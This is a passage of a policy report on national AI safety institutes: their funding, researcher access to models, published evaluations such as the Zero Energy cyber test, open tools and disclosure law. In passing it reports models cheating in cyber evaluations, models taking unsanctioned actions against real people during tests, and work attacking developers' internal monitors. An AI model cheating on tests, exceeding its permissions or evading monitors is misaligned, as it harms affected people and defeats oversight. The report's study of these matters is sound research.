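The first ten awards, called Catalyst Grants, came in June 2025. Brooks (2025), in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*, reported that each was worth C$100,000 for one year and could support up to two postdoctoral researchers. Paying even one salary from a grant of that size leaves little for computing.

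CIFAR also gave C$700,000 each to two larger teams, which it calls Solution Networks. Academica's *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks* names their leaders, who all work at universities in Ontario. One team studies how to reduce AI systems' bias against dialects, and the other studies how to protect courts from AI-generated content, neither of which depends much on early access to models.

The ten grants and two networks total C$2.4 million, which matches the figure for the programme's 2025 awards in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026). In October 2025, CIFAR invited proposals led by researchers in the social sciences and humanities, offering up to C$70,000 a year for up to two years.

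Canada also belongs to the coalition behind the UK-led Alignment Project. In February 2026 CIFAR committed C$1 million to four Canadian projects under it, each of which can receive up to C$165,000 a year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). The money would last about 18 months if all four received the maximum. Two of the awards went to Amii fellows Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang (Amii, 2026). Canada's membership is unlikely to give the researchers access to unreleased models, because the Alignment Project's published terms don't offer it.

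It is unclear whether the Canadian institute has any pre-deployment access of its own. Digital Today, a Korean technology news site, reported that by June 2026 OpenAI had signed memoranda with the institutes of only four countries: the United States, Britain, Japan and Korea. Canada could still have an arrangement with another developer, or a less formal one with OpenAI.

### Japan

In Japan, 12 ministries and agencies share one small institute. It opened in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), under a plan announced by METI, the economy ministry. The IPA has since changed its English name to the Innovation Platform Agency, judging by slides from the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026).

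The Japanese institute has partnership agreements with the IPA and four public research bodies: RIKEN (basic science), the National Institute of Informatics, or NII (computing), NICT (communications) and AIST (industrial technology).

The Japan AI Safety Institute had about 30 full-time and part-time staff in March 2026, according to its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). Its funding has grown much faster than its staff. The Cabinet Office's draft plan for strengthening the institute, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), lists ¥380 million from the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget and ¥8.8 billion from the fiscal 2025 one. At the plan's exchange rates, ¥8.8 billion is about £44 million, or $59 million. That is two-thirds of the UK institute's annual budget and nearly six times the US centre's, although supplementary funding may not recur.

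In December 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told ministers to aim for 200 staff, on the British model, and to recruit from ministries, industry and academia. The draft plan is for 60 people at first and 100 by fiscal 2028. The institute has trouble hiring because AI specialists are scarce and civil service rules limit what it can pay.

The Cabinet Office found that the institute lacked the staff and resources to build its own evaluation tools or test models, and had therefore produced only guidance for companies. The country's research bodies knew a good deal about AI safety, but the institute had used their results without managing to direct their work.

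These bodies are nevertheless the main way for researchers to take part. Some of the institute's staff also hold posts at RIKEN or the IPA. The Japan AI Safety Institute (2025) lists the partners' safety projects, which include NII's automated red teaming over several turns of conversation and RIKEN's analysis of how adversarial attacks work. A university can also work with the institute directly, as Kyoto University did in a joint study of AI law that examined how checks against technical standards could serve as evidence that a law is working.

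Researchers who contribute may get little credit. NII built a dataset to make Japanese-language models' answers safer, and the safety institute gave it to other countries under its own name, according to the Cabinet Office. During consultations on the draft plan, someone asked for a permanent forum where the partner bodies could speak frankly. The Cabinet Office now proposes to set one up and to make work with the safety institute better for researchers' careers.

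Companies play a larger part than universities in the institute's practical work. About ten, including NTT, NEC and Fujitsu, joined a task force to improve its evaluation software, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026). The new money will probably increase companies' share of the work. The institute is to commission datasets, tools and benchmarks from "private companies and others" under METI's spending plan, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026). Universities might qualify as "others", but officials evidently expect most contractors to be companies.

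Two American developers have signed memoranda with the Japan AI Safety Institute. Anthropic agreed in October 2025 to exchange information and best practices on how companies evaluate their models' capabilities, limitations and risks, according to the institute's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025). Anthropic's *Opening our Tokyo office* likewise describes collaboration on methods. OpenAI signed its memorandum in May 2026, which the institute's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました* (2026) summarises as an agreement to exchange views on evaluation, benchmarks and cybersecurity.

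Neither of the institute's summaries mentions access to models, but the government would like these relationships to lead to it. The Cabinet Office wants the institute to assess whether new products from companies with memoranda could be misused. Its roadmap starts with building a test environment, followed by evaluations, including tests of whether models can help with chemical and biological weapons. A committee of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party went further and recommended that developers worldwide commission the institute to assess frontier models before announcing them.

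The Japan AI Safety Institute describes itself as a virtual organisation whose members work under different information-management policies, which makes it hard to respond quickly. These differing policies could make developers hesitate to lend it unreleased models, since they would presumably want everyone with access to follow the same rules. The Cabinet Office proposes using Japan's security clearance system to protect information, which might reassure developers but could exclude academics without clearance.

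Restricted models have already reached Japan by another route. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic gave the government and some banks access to Claude Mythos, according to Japan Today's *Gov't, banks given access to latest Anthropic AI model for security*. Major banks had received OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber shortly before. Ministers welcoming the access talked about protecting banks and strengthening cyber defences, not about research. Japan Today does not name the Japanese institute among the recipients, so a bank's security team may have used Mythos before anyone at the institute did.

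### Singapore

The Singapore AI Safety Institute is part of the Digital Trust Centre, a national research centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU). The centre has a S$50 million grant from two government bodies, the Infocomm Media Development Authority and the National Research Foundation, according to the Digital Trust Centre's *About Us*. The grant began in October 2022, a year before the first AI safety institute existed, and supports research on digital trust in general, so it doesn't show how much the institute can spend.

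The Digital Trust Centre's *Research Grant Call* offers academics up to S$2 million per project, including indirect costs, so one award could exceed all ten of Canada's first Catalyst Grants combined. The call's scope includes AI problems such as unpredictable outputs and poor robustness. Applicants have to explain how their research matters to Singapore and how industry might use it.

A second scheme, the Digital Trust Centre's *Innovation Grant Call*, requires a university or research institute in Singapore to form a team with at least one company that has a presence there. The themes in the centre's *Grant Calls* include subjects not closely related to AI safety, such as digital identity and the analysis of private data, so an academic who studies dangerous capabilities in frontier models is competing with people who work on quite different problems.

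Because the institute is at NTU, a developer that lent it an unreleased model would be sending the model to a university centre, and the access agreement would have to list which of the centre's researchers could use it. An NTU professor who joined a joint project might only need to be added to that list. A professor at another university would be in much the same position as one in Britain.

The question of giving outside researchers access to models may not have come up yet in Singapore. It was not among the four countries whose institutes had memoranda with OpenAI by June 2026. GovTech Review's *Federal government and Anthropic sign MOU for AI safety research* (2026), published in April, lists only the American, British and Japanese institutes as Anthropic's partners. Neither list covers every developer, and a company can give an institute access to a model without first signing a memorandum.

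### Korea

The Korea AI Safety Institute opened in late 2024 in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. It belongs to the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large government-funded laboratory, and has divisions for policy, evaluation and technology. The government planned to start it with ten ETRI employees and some seconded staff, and to add about 20 people after the first year, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*.

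Its place inside ETRI soon drew criticism. The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* reported that the arrangement had some limitations and that the institute was short of people for international work.

Kim Myung-joo, a professor of information security at Seoul Women's University, runs the institute as its first director. At the opening ceremony, 24 organisations signed a memorandum to cooperate on research, policy and evaluation. Their consortium includes Seoul National University, the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, Korea University, and the technology companies Naver, KT and Kakao, according to The Korea Times (2024).

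Kim said that each company and university had presented what it could contribute. The Korea AI Safety Institute's *Collaboration* describes the institute's role as sharing information and helping members to cooperate on staff, technology and infrastructure. Infrastructure might be the most valuable of these to a university if it means shared computing or test systems. The consortium might also bring academics closer to Korean models than to American ones, because its members include Korean companies that build models. But Kim said the institute was there to help those companies compete by reducing risks, which may not suit a researcher who wants to publish the companies' failures.

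The Korean institute has also worked with the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank outside the consortium. The think tank's *Putting Research into Policy Action* (December 2025) described their recent collaboration on AI risks.

OpenAI signed a memorandum with the Korean institute in June 2026. Digital Today reported that the two will share knowledge about safety evaluations and benchmarks for high-risk fields, and exchange technical information to develop an evaluation system suited to the Korean language and society. The Korea Times' *Korea becomes 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026) gives much the same account. Neither report mentions access to models. The two sides had yet to agree on particular projects and a timetable.

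This kind of work could suit academics well. Testing a model in Korean requires people who understand how Korean scams and insults work, and universities have many people with that knowledge.

Anthropic may have gone a little further in an agreement with the South Korean government. OraCore's *South Korea and Anthropic deepen AI safety ties* lists red-team assessments of autonomous agents among the areas of cooperation and says the institute has a coordinating role. OraCore is a weak source for the terms of an agreement, and even if it is right, testers could do those assessments on models already on sale.

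### Joint tests by the international network

All four institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members test models together. The United States started the network, and Britain now coordinates it. The other members are Australia, the European Union, France and Kenya. The network first met in November 2024 and was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025.

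The network's second joint exercise examined how to evaluate models in different languages. Its members published an initial account in February 2025 and a detailed one in June, then presented their reports on the second and third exercises at a meeting in Vancouver in July. The smaller institutes contributed to this work. Japan led the network's joint testing track, according to the Cabinet Office, and the detailed reports are on the Singapore institute's website.

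The Japan AI Safety Institute's annual report does not identify the models used in these exercises or describe any role for universities. The models were probably public. Japan's memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, and Korea's with OpenAI, all came after the Vancouver meeting, so using an unreleased model from either company would have required a separate arrangement covering several governments. Using an open-weight model would have been much simpler.

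Academics could learn about the joint tests soon afterwards. In May 2025 the Japanese institute reported on them at the national conference of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, in a session on the safety of large models that it had helped to organise.

If the models were public, universities could also join the exercises without any developer's permission, though the network would have to invite them. A linguistics department in Nairobi, for example, could check whether a translated prompt keeps its meaning in Swahili, or mark the answers. The Japanese institute brought outsiders to a red-teaming challenge in Singapore in January 2026, but they came from private security companies.

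### Do institutes closer to universities get less access?

| Country | Host | Money or staff | Main way in for academics | Pre-deployment access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Federal government, with research run through CIFAR | C$27 million research programme | Research grants | Unclear; no OpenAI memorandum by June 2026 |
| Japan | IPA, on behalf of 12 ministries and agencies | ¥8.8 billion in the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget; about 30 staff | Work at or with the partner research bodies | Not in the summaries of its two memoranda; tests of new products planned |
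| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre at NTU | S$50 million for the whole centre | Grants from the centre | Unclear; no OpenAI memorandum by June 2026 |
| Korea | ETRI | About 30 staff planned | Membership of the consortium, through a university | Not in reports of its OpenAI memorandum |

The Cabinet Office classifies Britain and the United States as countries that build up their own ability to evaluate models, and Singapore, Canada and Korea as countries that rely on open source and the research community. The British and American institutes are also the two with well-documented pre-deployment access. This may suggest that developers avoid institutes with close ties to universities, but it does not prove it.

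With so few institutes, this could easily be a coincidence. If developers had picked two of the six (these five and Japan's) at random, they would have left out Singapore, Canada and Korea one time in five, because three of the 15 possible pairs include none of them.

Two of the cases also fit the pattern badly. Japan's institute probably has weaker ties to universities than the other three, since it belongs to a government agency and works largely with companies, yet it has no documented access either. Britain's institute has had a great deal of access while leading the Alignment Project, which gives its grants largely to academics. Even the US centre belongs to a scientific agency, NIST, that has long hosted thousands of visiting researchers.

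A narrower version of the claim has some support. The British and American staff who handle unreleased models work for the government, under its security rules, and no institute based at a university or research laboratory is known to have received such a model. But the only such institutes covered here are Singapore's and Korea's, and they differ from the British and American institutes in other ways that matter to a developer.

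One of these is the ability to test. A developer gains little by lending a model to an institute that can't evaluate it. By its government's account, Japan's institute was in that position in April 2026, even though its supplementary budget was several times the US centre's annual budget. If ability is what counts, Japan should begin to receive models once its test environment is ready, even though national research laboratories will help build and run it. If it doesn't, there must be another reason.

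Politics is another likely influence. Mythos reached Japan's government and banks after the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on a visit that it would come within two weeks. But close relations with Washington don't guarantee access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic let no organisation outside the United States test Mythos 5.1, a restriction that excluded the UK institute and the other four.

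Anthropic's 2026 memorandum with the Australian government provides for joint safety and security evaluations and for research with Australian universities, GovTech Review reported. This is some direct evidence that a developer doesn't mind an institute's academic connections, because Anthropic probably wouldn't have agreed to both in the same memorandum if it thought academics made an institute too risky to work with. The universities won't necessarily get unreleased models, though.

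## What findings and tools do the institutes release, and what can researchers do with them?

The institutes publish reports on particular models, studies that pool results from many models, and free software. Their findings also appear in developers' own documents. Academics can build on the software directly, but how far they can check the findings depends mostly on whether the model and the test are available outside the institute.

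Most of the releases are British. By November 2026 UK AISI had published nearly 100 blog posts, though many only announce grants, partnerships or meetings. The US centre has published few of its evaluations. The releases NIST listed in June included two evaluations of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and the two tests the centre ran jointly with Britain in 2024.

### The Zero Energy results

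The most detailed recent report on named models is the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026. In its tests, three OpenAI models tried to take control of Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
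| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Headlines focused on GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) also gives the medians, and a typical run took almost three times as long.

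Readers can do some checking with these numbers alone. A model with a 78% success rate would still win all 12 runs about 5% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05), so the result is strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra usually beats this network, but not that it always does.

Readers can also compare the result with another tester's. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of its hard cyber challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that neither model solved any of the hardest. Both testers found a large improvement, but the jump from no successes to all successes probably exaggerates it, because a moderate gain in skill can turn consistent failure into consistent success on a pass-or-fail test that uses a single network.

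The institute gave many caveats, several of which mean that a real network might be harder to attack. Zero Energy had no security staff to notice and respond to an intruder, and it lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The misconfigured router also gave the models a better start than intended, which the institute described as a position of "assumed compromise" (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*).

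The test may also understate what the models can do. Help Net Security reported that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results. The Jakarta Post quoted the institute as calling the findings "a floor, not a ceiling". GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

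The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. This could have made the test harder or easier, because the models had fewer ways in but also less to search.

### What a researcher would need to repeat the test

Money would not be the main obstacle, since twelve runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price would cost about $2,000, a small part of even the smallest Challenge Fund grant.

Getting the right model would be harder. The institute used a pre-release version with its cyber safeguards off, which OpenAI doesn't sell. Thesis9 reported that OpenAI's Daybreak programme offers approved security users a version that refuses fewer cyber requests, and that OpenAI still monitors how they use it. A university security group might qualify, but if its model didn't reproduce the institute's result, the group couldn't easily tell whether that result was wrong or the remaining safeguards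 had interfered.

The group would also need the network. The AI Security Institute's web page for the report links to the paper and a blog post, but not to the network, its code or the transcripts of the runs. SpecterOps also builds networks to order, so a well-funded group could commission a similar one. But if the group then got a different result, it couldn't tell whether the model or the network explained the difference.

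The transcripts would be the most useful addition for many academics, because studying them doesn't require using a model. An outsider with the records of all 23 successful runs could check how much each one depended on the accidental extra access. Transcripts would also help detect cheating, which UK AISI reported finding in all of its cyber evaluations in July 2026. A success rate doesn't show whether a model solved the problem in the way the testers intended.

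Even small discrepancies are difficult for outside researchers to resolve. In April 2026, the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview scored 73% on expert-level tasks. In its assessment of GPT-5.5, published on 30 April, Mythos scored 68.6% on the hardest tasks and GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, according to Digital Today. The institute may have changed the tasks or added more runs. The difference matters because GPT-5.5's score is higher than the later Mythos score but lower than the earlier one.

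### Reports on open-weight models

Outsiders can check much more when the model is open-weight. The US centre evaluated one such model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026, according to NIST. A university with enough processors can run its own tests on that model without asking anyone. It can repeat the centre's evaluation only if it has the centre's test questions. Without them, it can still check whether a different test leads to the same conclusion.

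UK AISI and the US centre also published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, another open-weight model, in the summer of 2026. They found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks. An academic could check the Kimi K3 results, and could test the closed models as an ordinary customer, with the models' safeguards on.

An institute's special access matters least in these evaluations, because anyone can obtain the model. The US centre has since stopped publishing its research, so academics can't rely on it for more evaluations like these.

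### Studies that pool many models

The best-known pooled study is the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, which draws on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems. It covers capabilities in cyber, chemistry, biology and other subjects. The institute began evaluating models in November 2023 and described the report as its first public analysis of the trends.

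Pooled results are useful to researchers who want to know how fast AI is improving. An economist forecasting the cost of cybercrime, for example, may need the rate of progress but not the name of each model. Pooled results can't be used to compare two companies' safeguards, because they don't identify the models.

Some pooled studies contain knowledge that outsiders could hardly get any other way. In July 2026, UK AISI published early lessons from attacking frontier developers' internal monitors, the systems that companies use to watch their own models for misbehaviour. Academics can't buy access to such monitors, so even general lessons about their weaknesses are valuable, but the same lack of access prevents academics from testing those lessons themselves.

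### Passages in system cards

A system card is a developer's description of a new model's abilities, risks and safety tests. It can include results from outside testers, and it usually appears before anything an institute publishes itself. OpenAI released its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) alongside GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, two weeks before the institute's report on Zero Energy came out.

The developer writes the card, however, and may describe outside tests very briefly. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI claims the model resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. It cites "internal and external jailbreak testing" as part of the evidence, but the claim doesn't include the external testers' names or the number of attacks. A reader can't tell from the claim whether a government institute took part.

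Researchers can later check the card against an institute's own report. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its risk framework. One criterion for that rating is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. According to Thesis9, the UK institute concluded that the Zero Energy results support the rating. This is better than relying on the company's claim alone, although academics still have to trust the institute.

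### Inspect and other open tools

The UK institute's software is probably its most useful release for academics who want to run their own experiments. UK AISI made its testing framework, Inspect, open source in April 2024. Researchers can use it to give a model a set of tasks, let the model use tools or hold a conversation over several turns, and score the results, using a second model as the marker if necessary. In November 2024 the institute added Inspect Evals, a collection of dozens of ready-made tests.

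Later tools address specific problems in testing AI agents. The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit helps researchers run agents in a contained environment, and ControlArena supports experiments on controlling untrustworthy models. Inspect Scout and Transect help them analyze transcripts that would take too long to read in full.

Another tool, optstop, could save academics money by ending repeated runs of a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough. Suppose a researcher wants a standard error of five percentage points. A task that a model passes half the time needs 100 runs (0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² = 100), but one that it passes 95% of the time needs only 19, so running both 100 times would waste 81 runs.

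The US centre mostly contributes guidance on methods. For example, NIST AI 800-3 argues that evaluators get more statistically valid results if they explicitly choose a statistical model for analysing them.

A doctoral student could use these tools, which are much like the software the institute uses, to measure how removing an open-weight model's safeguards changes its behaviour. The student doesn't need a developer's permission and can alter the test as often as necessary. However, the student can't use Inspect to test a model that no one will provide access to.

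### How soon the findings appear

| Release | Example | When it appeared | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | GPT-6.2 | On the day of release | Compare the developer's claims with later tests |
| Report on named closed models | Claude Mythos Preview | Six days after its announcement | Check the statistics and reasoning |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | 14 days after release | The same |
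| Pooled study | *Frontier AI Trends Report* | Two years after testing began | Use the overall rate of progress |
| Open tool | Inspect | Five months after the institute's launch | Run and change the software |

The institute publishes reports on single models quickly by academic standards. By contrast, its study of political persuasion appeared in *Science* about seven months after the fieldwork ended. Still, customers had GPT-6.2 Astra for 14 days before outside researchers could read the Zero Energy results.

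### Can findings replace access?

Published findings are enough for many readers. After the Zero Energy results came out, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours and to review any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier. A company can follow that advice without using the model. Haigh also cautioned that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. A policy researcher who reads both the result and that warning is reasonably well informed.

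Academics may even learn more from a report than from access to a model. Few university groups could spend five months building a network like Zero Energy. Most would learn less about GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability from a login alone than from the institute's paper.

Outside researchers can't use a published score to answer questions the institute didn't test. For example, a computer scientist can't tell from GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes on a network without a security team whether it would still succeed with one watching. The institute plans to test the next version of Zero Energy from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside, which should show how much the extra access mattered. Researchers will have to wait for the institute to decide to test the effect of a security team.

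The score also depends on how much computing the testers allowed. Mythos Preview's performance on a simulated network was still improving at the 100-million-token limit, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. UK AISI found that raising such limits changes a model's measured ability and how fast frontier models appear to improve. An outside researcher who suspects that the limit was too low needs access to the model to check.

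SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation outside government, provides the clearest recent example of what access adds. OpenAI gave it several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra before release, including one with no biological safeguards. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes an early version that had the separate biological filters switched off but was still supposed to refuse dangerous requests by itself. It rarely refused in a test about evading screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request in that test.

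An ordinary customer could not have found this fault, because every version with the full safeguards always refused the requests. A high refusal rate in a published report would also have hidden it. The UK institute might have found the fault if it had looked, so the case doesn't prove that academics are needed. But testers with different specialities look for different things, and SecureBio found the fault early enough for OpenAI to fix it before release.

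For cyber research, the lack of access may be partly temporary. Help Net Security reported Haigh's prediction that open-weight models will probably match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, when academics could study those abilities freely. But AISI warned that its comparison of open and closed models can't be used to predict whether open ones will reproduce the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Even from an equally capable open model, academics would learn little about how well OpenAI's safeguards worked in 2026.

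## What stops an institute from sharing more of what it knows?

When the British government founded its institute, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) promised to "make its work available to the world". Three months later, the AI Safety Institute (2024) aimed to publish only "a select portion" of its results and to restrict anything proprietary, sensitive or related to national security. It would also keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests.

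AISI still gives much the same reason for not releasing everything, which is that its results often contain sensitive material. The material may be sensitive because the institute promised a developer to keep it confidential, the law protects it, the government has classified it, or publishing it could help an attacker.

An example shows how these barriers differ. Suppose a member of the UK institute's red team is testing a model three weeks before its release and discovers that the filter meant to block questions about biological weapons misses any request placed near the end of a very long document.

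### What the institutes have promised developers

On the first day, only staff on the named list for that model would know about the flaw. They would check it and then tell the developer, probably within days.

An institute would probably need the developer's permission to share what it knows with anyone else. The confidentiality terms are mostly secret, so it is hard to be more definite. UK AISI applies the government's procedures for commercially sensitive information to all its safety evaluations and adds measures of its own. The US centre's memoranda provide for sharing test results in confidence.

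The US centre might hear about the flaw next. The two institutes agreed to share research insights and access to models under their 2024 partnership, according to the AI Security Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. A phone call might be enough if the centre was testing the same model, but otherwise British staff would risk revealing a product that the developer hadn't announced.

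Even the names of tested models can be confidential. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the institute had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, as it had to Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, declined to say. In his answer of 14 January, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he said the government gives no "running commentary" on the models it is testing or can use, because of commercial and security sensitivities. He added that the institute aims to publish results where possible.

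The government has not been consistent about naming developers. In May 2024 the institute published results for five models under colour names, and Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted that the institute had not identified the developers. Six months later, officials disclosed that it had tested 16 models in its first year, including one from OpenAI (Hersey, 2024, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*).

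In September 2026, after Anthropic had reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, a government spokesperson volunteered that the institute had tested OpenAI's most powerful model the week before (ITPro, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Narayan had refused to give this kind of information. Officials apparently decide case by case what to disclose, and are more willing to name a model when it helps the government's argument.

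### Who has the last word on a publication?

If the institute drafts a paper about the flaw, the developer might have the right to read the draft, delay it or delete parts of it. Universities that take research money from companies often let the sponsor read a draft and delay publication for a month or two to protect trade secrets or apply for a patent, but they usually refuse to let the sponsor block publication entirely.

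No published term gives a developer any of these rights over the British or American institute's reports, though the unpublished terms could. There is no documented case of a developer striking out text. Grantees and contractors publish under separate terms, which can also require the government's consent.

Some developers kept their models anonymous in the published results of the 2025 attack contest, which limited what readers could learn. But Gray Swan ran that contest, so this doesn't prove that developers have the same influence over the institute's own reports.

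Companies also sometimes publish the details themselves. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic described work in which both institutes had looked for weaknesses in their systems. The AI Security Institute welcomed these accounts in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, and NIST referred readers to the companies' blogs for the improvements the companies had made. An academic could therefore learn about the flaws the companies chose to describe, but could not tell whether there were others.

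A more recent case suggests that the UK institute can publish news that developers would dislike. In August 2026 it disclosed that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). The companies either had no veto over the disclosure or chose not to use it.

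Governments may be a bigger obstacle. The US centre has stopped publishing its research, which no single developer's objection would explain. The parent department of Britain's AI Security Institute could presumably block a report too. That department is now the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work, according to the institute's official page. The institute was part of DSIT when it made many of the arrangements described so far.

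### Freedom of information in Britain

Anyone can ask the British government for an access agreement or a test report under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. Officials normally have 20 working days to answer, but they can refuse if an exemption applies. For some exemptions, they must also weigh the public interest in disclosure. The US Freedom of Information Act has fewer relevant exemptions.

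| Exemption | What it protects | Must officials weigh the public interest? |
|---|---|---|
| UK section 23 | Information from or about security bodies | No |
| UK section 24 | National security in general | Yes |
| UK section 36 | Frank advice and the effective conduct of public affairs | Yes |
| UK section 41 | Information that others supplied in confidence | Indirectly, because it can justify breaking a confidence |
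| UK section 43 | Trade secrets and commercial interests | Yes |
| US Exemption 1 | Properly classified information | No |
| US Exemption 4 | Trade secrets and confidential commercial information from outside government | No |

Section 23 could apply to much of the institute's work. It covers information that a security body supplied "directly or indirectly" or that "relates to" one, and The National Archives explains that the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reads "relates to" widely. GCHQ is one of the listed bodies, and the NCSC is part of it. If an academic requested the NCSC's comments on the design of Zero Energy, officials could probably refuse without having to show that disclosure would cause harm.

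An access agreement might be easier to obtain than the information a developer supplies under it. Section 41 protects only information the government obtained from someone else. In 2006 a tribunal decided that section 41 did not generally cover a contract between Derry City Council and Ryanair, because the two sides had negotiated its terms. By that reasoning, officials who wanted to withhold a whole access agreement would need another exemption, most likely section 43 or 24, and would then have to weigh the public interest.

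The Information Commissioner is not known to have ruled on the institute's access agreements. A government department refused one request for its legal agreements with 14 organisations, including two Anthropic companies, because of the cost. Central departments can refuse requests that would cost more than £600 to answer, which is 24 hours of staff time at £25 an hour. A request for one named agreement would be much less likely to exceed that limit.

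DSIT was more helpful when someone asked about a conference involving the institute. It confirmed that it held the information and explained that the conference was mainly intended for companies that had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. But the choice of conference guests is much less sensitive than the terms for testing an unreleased model.

Two rulings about DSIT's other work give some idea of how a dispute might end. In ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)* (2025), the Commissioner let the department withhold, under sections 36 and 43, records of meetings with Amazon about an £8 billion investment. In ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025), he let it withhold information connected with the 2024 general election under section 24, though DSIT released more information during the investigation.

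A tribunal was less sympathetic to HMRC, the tax authority, which had refused to confirm or deny using generative AI. HMRC had already confirmed that it held the information, and offered no evidence that admitting it would increase fraud. The tribunal ruled that the risk of harm must be "real, actual or of substance", according to SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools*.

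A requester could use the same argument against a blanket refusal to name tested models, especially since officials have already named several. But the case concerned a different exemption, and decisions at that level don't bind later tribunals.

An academic who requested the report about the flawed filter would most likely get a refusal. Challenging it through internal review, a complaint to the ICO and an appeal could take more than a year, and by then the developer might have retired the model.

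### Trade secrets and information requests in the United States

If the US centre had found the flaw, its staff could have faced prosecution for revealing it. Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority can go to prison for up to a year and must lose their job. The same law applies to a professor on loan from a university under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act.

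A guest researcher generally doesn't, so the centre would rely on the guest agreement and ordinary criminal law against stealing trade secrets. The developer could also sue the guest under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016.

A flaw is not obviously a trade secret. Broadly, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The filter's design could easily qualify. Its failure on long documents is a defect rather than an asset, but describing that failure may reveal part of the design. A cautious government lawyer would probably advise staff to treat both as secret.

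The same uncertainty affects information requests. Exemption 4 covers commercial information "obtained from a person", meaning someone outside the federal government. The developer's description of its filter would qualify, but a score that the centre's staff produced might not, unless it revealed something the developer had supplied. Congress dealt with a similar problem for joint research under a CRADA by letting agencies withhold commercially valuable results for up to five years. The centre's agreements with developers are memoranda, not CRADAs, so this protection may not apply.

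American law also has no general exemption from disclosure for information that is dangerous but unclassified. An official who wanted to keep a working attack from the public would therefore have an incentive to classify it.

A requester may wait a long time for any answer. On 7 August 2026 the non-profit Protect Democracy requested the full text of the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models before release, and asked for the documents within 20 business days (*Combined FOIA Requests*, 2026).

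Protect Democracy (2026) told a court that by the start of September, shortly before that period ended, neither the Treasury nor the Commerce Department's export-control bureau had acknowledged the request. The White House science office had replied that it could not accept requests sent as attachments and asked for the text in an email. This dispute is about the framework, not the US centre's agreements, but an academic who wanted those agreements would also face a wait and might need a lawyer.

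### Classified findings

A developer can release an institute from a promise, but it can't declassify government information. Suppose the red team had found the flawed filter by imitating a real terrorist group's methods, which it had learned from an intelligence report. The government might then classify the finding as Secret, even though the model was a commercial product.

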